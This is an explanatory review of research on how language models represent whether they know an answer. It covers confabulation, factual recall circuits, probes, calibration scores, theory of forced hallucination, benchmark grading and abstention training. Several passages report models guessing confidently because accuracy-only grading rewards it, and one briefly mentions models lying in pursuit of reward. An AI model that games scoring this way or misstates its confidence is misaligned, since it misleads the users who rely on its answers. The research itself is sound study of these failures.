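# How Language Models Represent Whether They Know an Answer

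## What it means for a language model to know an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training on a huge amount of text leaves many facts recoverable from the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model can answer factual questions without looking anything up. It can also produce an answer when it has no relevant fact.

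Michael Jordan is a famous basketball player, and Michael Batkin is an invented athlete. A base model, which is trained only to continue text, treats a question about either man's sport as a sentence to finish. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was run without its chat formatting, so that it behaved like a base model, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". This is a reasonable prediction, because a sentence that starts that way nearly always ends with a sport. A chat model is a base model trained further to act as an assistant. With the chat formatting restored, Haiku answered "Basketball" for Jordan, and for Batkin it apologised that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Declining for lack of knowledge is called abstention, to distinguish it from a safety refusal, where the model declines because a request is harmful.

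Base models show the guessing habit on a larger scale. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) gave Pythia, a family of base models whose training text is all public, the names of real people, companies and products, along with similar-sounding invented names. The median real name occurred between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the type of question, and the median invented name at most twice. The larger models favoured a specific place or company for invented names just as they did for real ones, even over vaguer phrases that would have been true, such as "his hometown". Yet a simple classifier could tell real names from invented ones very well from the models' internal states, so the models represented the difference even though it had almost no effect on their output.

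### Four meanings of "know"

People who say a model knows something may mean that it recognises the subject of the question, that it stores the particular fact asked for, that it can tell a right answer from a wrong one when given both, or just that it tends to answer rather than abstain. All four are true when a model is asked what sport Michael Jordan played, which is why they are easy to confuse.

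A model can recognize a name more easily than it can learn a particular fact about the person. It may have seen Michael Jordan's name many times in training without storing who taught him in third grade. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 12,293 fill-in questions and grouped the subjects by their Wikipedia page views. Even for the most viewed group, only 52% of the answers were right. Page views are only a rough measure of how often a name appeared in training, but the model almost certainly recognizes names that popular. Models probably less often store a fact about someone but fail to recognize the name in the question. For example, a small model might store Elton John's birthplace but fail to say where Reginald Dwight was born, because it doesn't connect his birth name to that fact.

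According to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact by checking whether it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model may pass on one wording and fail on another with the same meaning. It is also unclear whether knowing one fact requires knowing related facts, for example whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. In the paper's survey, philosophers and computer scientists preferred different definitions of knowledge.

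*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) scores many candidate answers to a question rather than a single output, and defines knowledge of the fact as the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. All the candidates are of the right type (only people for "who is X married to?"), so ranking the right answer above nonsense doesn't count as knowledge. The score can be the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to each piece of text it produces, or the output of a classifier that reads the model's internal state. On about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked answers better in all three models tested, with an average relative gain of 40% and a range from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

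For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it by hand. So a model can contain enough information to recognize the right answer among several options but be unable, in practice, to generate it. The judgment may not be entirely the model's own, since the researchers trained the classifier on about 2,000 labelled questions.

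A model's willingness to answer can change without any change in the facts it has stored. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put trivia questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in many wordings. When the instructions asked only for an answer, the models gave a confident wrong answer every time to 36% of the questions they had got wrong. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" reduced the share to 4%. This drop somewhat overstates the improvement, because a question left the confident group if the model expressed uncertainty under even one of the conditions. Still, much of the models' apparent confidence in wrong answers depended on which replies the instructions allowed.

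### Confabulation and other errors

A confabulation, such as the pickleball answer, is a specific, plausible answer that a model produces without the knowledge to support it. Many other false answers are learned from the training text, as when a model reliably repeats a popular misconception it has read thousands of times. Cheang and colleagues contrast two errors about birthplaces. Answering "Portland" for Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, has no basis in what the model learned, while answering "Chicago" for Barack Obama rests on a real association in the training text. Models recall errors of the second kind in much the same way as facts.

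Researchers disagree about which errors count as confabulations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* applies the term to errors where the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The paper distinguishes such cases from learned misconceptions, lies told in pursuit of a reward and systematic failures of reasoning. Kim and colleagues call an error a confabulation only if no rewording, instruction or sampling setting recovers the right answer. They call other errors "semantic illusions", after the people who say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know that it was Noah. Under their definition, the sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because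 the model gives the right answer in some samples.

Neither test measures knowledge directly. A right answer on one draw in ten may be luck, particularly when there are few candidates to choose from. In Kim and colleagues' data, Gemma answered its median recoverable question correctly on only 17% of rewordings, and Llama on 13%. A model can also give the same guess every time if one answer seems obvious.

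Confabulation follows a pattern across topics. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) measured how well models recall scholarly references and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results based on model size and how often the topic occurs in training data. The curve accounts for about 60% of the variation across 16 models. At the bottom of the curve, models make up formulaic references.

### How a model recalls a fact

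A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a component called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token at a time, somewhat like a lookup memory. For token i at layer ℓ:

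x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + attention(i, ℓ) + MLP(i, ℓ)

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so in "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the hidden state at "Batkin" cannot reflect the words that follow. It can carry a familiarity signal, which indicates that the model has seen the name often in training, but it cannot show whether the model knows this particular fact. This limit does not apply when a question mentions the sport before the name.

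The usual account of recall comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the model correctly continues with "Apple".

In the early layers, the MLPs enrich the hidden state at the subject's last token until it encodes many of the subject's attributes. Researchers translated that hidden state into a ranking of words and found that close to half of the top 50 also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut the share of words that matched Wikipedia by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

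Attention in the middle layers then carries information to the last position of the prompt, first from the words that state the relation ("is owned by") and later from the subject. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the last position to the subject over a window of layers, which lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%.

In the upper layers, attention extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention update to the last position had the final answer as its top-ranked word. That word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject state, so extraction involves a good deal of selection. Attention both carries and extracts information, so the boundary between these steps is not sharp.

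*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the enrichment in idealised form. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that tends to be active for one recognisable thing. When a "Michael Jordan" feature is active, the MLP weights leading out of it add the facts associated with him, but an invented name has no such feature to activate.

Later work supports the general account but complicates the details. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models but found that early attention contributes more in models based on Qwen. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that recalling a single fact in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B usually requires several layers, often not adjacent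 ones, and that most facts have at least one backup route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) adds that facts that depend on a date also use a direct route from the date to the final position, parallel to the one through the subject. All these experiments traced answers that the model got right, so they don't show what the same mechanisms do when the model has no fact to recall.

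### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict something from a model's hidden states. It learns a weight for each number in the hidden state and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Srinivas and colleagues trained theirs on the hidden state at the last token of a name, to predict whether the name was real. A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it, and Pythia apparently did not use it.

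Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's hidden state and seeing how its behaviour changes. The hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength. *Do I Know This Entity?* used a sparse autoencoder to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a name, and reports that they causally affect the model's behaviour. But a large enough α can create hidden states that never occur in ordinary use.

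Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of the model into another. Hochman and colleagues pair "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with the same prompt about Bill Gates. If copying Merkel's hidden state at some layer into the Gates run changes the output from "English" to "German", that state contains information the answer depends on. In a common variant, researchers add noise to the subject, restore one clean hidden state, and measure how much of the right answer's probability is recovered.

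### Scoring a confidence signal

A probe's output is a number attached to an answer, and so is stated confidence, the figure that a model reports when someone asks how sure it is. Such a number can be good in two quite different ways. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five of them right, with these confidences:

| Confidence | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
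|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Only two pairs are in the wrong order, those that set the wrong answer at 0.92 against the right ones at 0.90 and 0.88. The AUROC is 23/25, or 0.92. (Gekhman and colleagues' measure of knowledge is much the same count, made within a single question.)

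A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard measure, expected calibration error. It sorts answers into buckets by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers. For example, suppose ten answers are sorted into buckets 0.2 wide. The six most confident answers have an average confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.83, a gap of 0.10. The other four have an average confidence of 0.75 and are all wrong, a gap of 0.75. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.36, so the confidence scores are badly calibrated even though they mostly rank correct answers above wrong ones.

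Replacing every confidence with 0.5 reduces the calibration error to zero, because half the answers are right. It also reduces the AUROC to 0.5, because the confidences no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. Despite this loss, the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improves from 0.31 to 0.25, where lower is better.

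Ranking matters more than calibration for catching invented answers. Discarding the answers scored below 0.8 in the table raises accuracy from 50% to 83%, however inflated the scores are. A developer with enough labelled answers can also repair calibration by rescaling the scores, but rescaling that keeps their order will not improve the AUROC. The AUROC also depends on which wrong answers the test includes. If the wrong answers all concern invented names and the right answers all concern famous ones, a signal that only tracks whether a name is familiar will score close to 1.0, even though it cannot detect an invented answer about a famous person, such as the name of Michael Jordan's third-grade teacher.

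## Why training produces guessing and why it produces abstention

The theory of why models guess mostly concerns pretraining, which produces a base model. Whether a model abstains depends heavily on the examples in the later training that turns a base model into a chat model.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that under idealised conditions a base model that predicts text well must invent facts at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. They use "hallucination" for any plausible falsehood, a broader category than confabulation, but the errors in their proof are all confabulations.

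The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a model trains on a million true posts about lunches, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that no other post mentions. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next item will be new as the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%. If many lunches appeared only once, many others were probably left out of the sample by chance.

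A model that predicts such posts well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to lunches absent from its training data. It cannot distinguish the real ones from the far more numerous false ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements. The lunches mentioned once serve only to estimate the 20%. The model may have memorised all of them, and its errors concern lunches that never appeared in training.

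For at least 99% of training sets, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, so the last term is only 0.007 for a million posts. Miscalibration measures how far the probabilities of the model's statements differ from how often such statements occur in real text, not the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The third term is negligible for lunches. But a birthday has only 364 false alternatives, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless.

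The theorem also assumes that each document states at most one fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the theorem needs a further assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Without that assumption, the bound is uninformative once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

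Kalai and Vempala do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A model that only outputs the word "yay" makes no false statements, though it predicts text very poorly. Later training can reduce hallucination if developers accept worse calibration.

### Generating compared with judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to prompts and to training text that includes "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Both compare generating statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can serve as the judge if it accepts every statement to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|,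 where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the rate at which the model generates errors, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the test it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The proof treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. Each error in the test has a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model accepts an error, it must generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is twice its weight. If the model rejects true statements, some real text consists of statements to which it gives low probability, meaning at most 1/|E|. When δ is small, the model produces low-probability statements about as often as real text does. Valid low-probability statements make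 up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, because there are at most |V| of them. The other low-probability statements it produces are errors.

Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if δ were not zero, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would improve the model's predictions. Where the data have a learnable pattern, as in spelling, the model can distinguish valid answers from errors well, and the bound allows a low error rate. For birthdays missing from the training data, it does no better than chance, so err_iiv is near 1/2 and the lower bound on the error rate approaches 1.

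For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a version that does work for birthdays:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to one question, and sr is the fraction of the N training examples whose question is answered in no other example. With 100 million birthday examples and sr = 0.20, the bound is 0.20 − 0.006 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% for a calibrated model.

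In the supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to this bound. It memorises every birthday it has seen and picks random dates for everyone else. It also outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as that reply follows the question in real text, whether or not it has memorised the answer. So in this idealised setting, adding "I don't know" to the training text makes a model abstain more often, but not specifically when it lacks the answer.

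This theorem assumes error-free text, a single way to write each fact, and test prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training prompts. Relaxing those assumptions would probably raise the error rate. The theorem also assumes that answers are random and unrelated to one another. Relaxing that assumption could lower the error rate, because real facts often come with clues, such as a surname that suggests a birthplace, and a model can use them to guess better than chance.

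In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in small models by controlling how often facts repeat. They first trained models that predict each word from the previous one on 10,000 samples of facts about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose.

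They then fine-tuned small language models on synthetic biographies, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. The repetition made the models overconfident about those examples. In T5-Small, it cut hallucinations by about 40% while the share of facts seen once stayed at 28%. But in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chat models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. The direction of the T5-Small result supports the theory, but repetition does not look like a dependable way to reduce hallucinations.

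### Errors about facts the model has read

Facts seen once do not explain every fabrication. Models invent references even though most books and articles are mentioned in many places, and the bound does not account for these errors. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) treats limited capacity as a separate source of error, because a model without enough memory for all the facts it has read will recall some of them unreliably.

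According to *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026), a model with limited memory for random facts does best by giving high confidence to every fact and also to some falsehoods. Removing the last few of these false positives takes a great deal of memory, unless the model forgets or declines to answer more often.

The two accounts differ on whether a model's confidence can reveal a guess. In the calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct, a guessed birthday gets a probability of at most 1 in 365, which is low enough to identify it as a guess. In the limited-memory account, some falsehoods get the same confidence as facts, so no confidence threshold can separate the two. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) derives a related limit for any rule that accepts claims based on a score. If the score carries little information about truth, the rule cannot accept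 a much larger share of true claims than of false ones.

### How grading rewards guessing

Later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-answer database and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that guessing persists because most benchmarks developers use to compare models score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

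They propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) = (p−t)/(1−t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. The table gives the expected score at several penalties.

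| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, any answer with a chance of being right beats abstaining, however slim the chance.

Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust. This tests whether the model can change its behaviour to suit the stakes. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead tests products that answer from retrieved documents without telling them the penalty, so it measures how readily they abstain by default. Its penalty is 4, which makes answering worthwhile from 80% confidence.

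Results from two OpenAI models show how much instructions matter. Kalai and colleagues gave both models the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first on their own and then with a statement that abstaining would earn no credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
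| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without an added instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. Instructing GPT-5-mini to guess almost eliminated its abstentions and added about 62 answers per hundred questions, but only about 6 more correct answers. If its original answers stayed roughly the same, the new ones were right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the questions it originally answered. So GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained when it lacked the answer, though a short instruction was enough to override this.

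The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. When the questions didn't state the grading rule, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28 under a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. Once the questions stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. At zero penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

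These experiments changed the prompts and the grading but not the training. They are good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but they do not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers optimising for those scores.

### How later training teaches abstention

Developers can teach abstention directly by training a model on examples of declining to answer. The technical reports on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 both describe using such examples in later training. Choosing the examples is difficult because the right reply depends on what the model being trained knows. Training it to say "I don't know" about a fact it has stored may teach it to withhold knowledge, and training it to give a correct answer it doesn't know may teach it to guess.

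*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that a fine-tuned model tends to treat unfamiliar questions the way its fine-tuning data treated unfamiliar examples. A model fine-tuned to answer questions about obscure people with specific dates will tend to produce specific dates for other obscure people, while one fine-tuned to answer "I don't know" will tend to do that instead.

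Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning on facts that were new to the model. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, hallucination fell at first and rose later. Kang's finding suggests a possible reason for the rise, since every such example trains the model to give a definite answer that its existing knowledge does not support.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the training examples that most affect whether a model abstains. They fine-tuned four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. For each model, they used influence functions to estimate how a slight change in one example's weight would alter the model's tendency to abstain on 300 held-out questions. Most of these questions had no known answer or a false premise.

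One example ranked as helpful to abstention paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a reply that none could be provided for a fictional character. In an example ranked as harmful, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply compared them confidently anyway.

The researchers then changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples and retrained each model. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Keeping the questions but rewriting the replies worked much better. Rewriting the replies to decline the questions increased abstention on unanswerable questions, and rewriting them to give answers reduced it. Both changes had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples. In most models,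 the effect of rewriting examples ranked as harmful built up gradually, while rewriting those ranked as helpful often caused an early jump that faded.

So a small number of replies can shift abstention in either direction, and the content of those replies matters more than their weight. Abstention learned this way may still be narrow. Luo and colleagues cite earlier findings that it often fails to carry over to new domains and that further fine-tuning can erode it. Their main measure counts only how often a model declines unanswerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. However, they also report that the changes stayed concentrated on the targeted behaviour. The questions in their main test have no documented or generally agreed answer, so a model could learn to recognise such questions without learning to check whether it has stored a particular fact.

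## What answers, abstentions and stated confidence show from outside

Anyone who can send a model questions can count its answers and abstentions and ask it to state its confidence, without access to its hidden states. Much of the research on whether models know what they know relies on this kind of evidence.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They introduced two measures that later work still uses. For the first, P(True), the researchers have the model answer a question, then prompt it with the question, its answer, and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

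Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably well calibrated but did less to help it rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer questions. Models of every size were better at grading answers from smaller models. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to catch because they are answers to which it tends to give high probability.

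The second measure, P(IK), is the model's estimate, made before answering, of the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the share that were right. Because the extra output reads the model's hidden state, P(IK) is not purely an outside measure. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well P(IK) ranked questions from other tasks.

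| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration transferred worse than ranking. The predictor trained only on trivia gave almost every story passage a low score, and its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%.

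P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave an 18% chance that it knew the answer. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without added context. For maths problems, P(IK) was lower with wrong hints than with good ones, but the wrong hints still partly misled the model.

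### How often current models abstain

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests models on hard factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero, so this is the rule described earlier with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

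When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. Although Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, the leading scores are now much higher: 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for its Claude Fable 5.1. We can work out roughly how two of these models reached their scores from the published figures.

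| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the answer it usually guesses, while Gemini usually abstains. If the penalty for a wrong answer rose to 3 points and both models' answers stayed the same, Gemini would score about 45 and Fable about 2. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might abstain more if it were told the penalty.

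Later releases have changed the accuracy ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 now answers the most questions correctly, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the current version of the benchmark, at 4%. On an earlier version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that size can't have stored many of the facts being tested, but it could get such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

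Developers also publish their own figures, which can depend heavily on how they measure. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the performance users would get.

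### Stated confidence depends on the wording

If stated confidence measured something stable in the model, different ways of asking for it should give similar results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six sets, three factual and three mathematical. The researchers asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −2 and a pass scored 0.

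The researchers decided in advance that the formats should rank the questions similarly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.60 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing.

Part of the problem is that about seven in eight of the stated confidence numbers were 90 or higher, which leaves little difference in ranking to compare. But the formats also contradicted each other. With a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should always answer. Yet the models declined to answer in 27% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more.

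Ghosh and colleagues also rescaled the confidence labels to match accuracy, then compared them with the agreement among ten sampled answers, on 842 questions of which the models got 28% right. The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration penalty − resolution + p(1−p)

Here p is the overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers with high and low confidence, so it is zero for a score that never varies. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical model that always states 28% confidence.

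| Signal | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |

Stated confidence has the lower calibration error of the two real signals, but largely because it stays near the average. Agreement separates right answers from wrong ones about twice as well, but takes roughly ten times as much computation. Qwen2.5 is an old and small model family by current standards, so these numbers may not hold for the leading models.

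Some benchmarks now deliberately vary the wording. Artificial Analysis (2026) uses ten phrasings of the "I don't know" option in a multiple-choice version of its factual test. Another of its tests reorders the options or negates the question, and checks whether the model's probabilities stay consistent. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that replacing one option in a multiple-choice exam with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and that their models chose the new option too rarely.

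### Training better stated confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to train Gemma 3 4B, a small open chat model from Google, to state its confidence more accurately. Before training, Gemma gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions, though only 57% were right. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.554, where guessing would score 0.5.

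Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and counted how many were right. The count set the target for the model's stated confidence, from 5% for none right to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan limited training to questions where the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching it false answers. After this training, the AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 50%.

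Gemma got most questions either right or wrong on all ten tries, and the filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions therefore had a target of 95%, and the model learned to output 95% confidence for every question.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control run with the same confidence targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the improvement did not come from learning the format. After training, the model's stated confidence was either 5% or 95%, about equally often. Answers given at 95% were right 77% of the time, and those given at 5% were right 22% of the time. The stated confidence therefore ranked answers usefully but was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of about 0.18. Accuracy on the trivia questions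 was still about 7 points lower than before training.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, so most of the gain did not transfer. Cacioli describes the method as teaching the model to report how consistent its answers are, but the targets were based on the number of right answers, not matching ones, so setting them required the answer key. Gemma may have learned which kinds of questions it tends to get right.

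### Does a model know more about itself than an observer does?

People often have information that an observer lacks about whether they are guessing. If a language model has such privileged access, it should predict its own correctness better than another model can from the same evidence.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two models of similar size. They trained each model to predict whether its own answers to MMLU questions were right, and separately to predict whether the other model's answers were right. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC.

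| Predictor | Qwen's correctness, question only | Llama's correctness, question only | Qwen's correctness, with answer | Llama's correctness, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 | 0.838 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.784 | 0.788 |

With the answer visible, Qwen was much more accurate than Llama at judging whether Llama's answers were correct. But this version of the test mostly measures knowledge of the subject. Qwen scores higher on MMLU and can often identify a wrong answer because it can answer the question correctly itself.

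The question-only version is a fairer test of self-knowledge. In that version, Qwen was slightly better than Llama at predicting Qwen, but Llama was no better than Qwen at predicting Llama.

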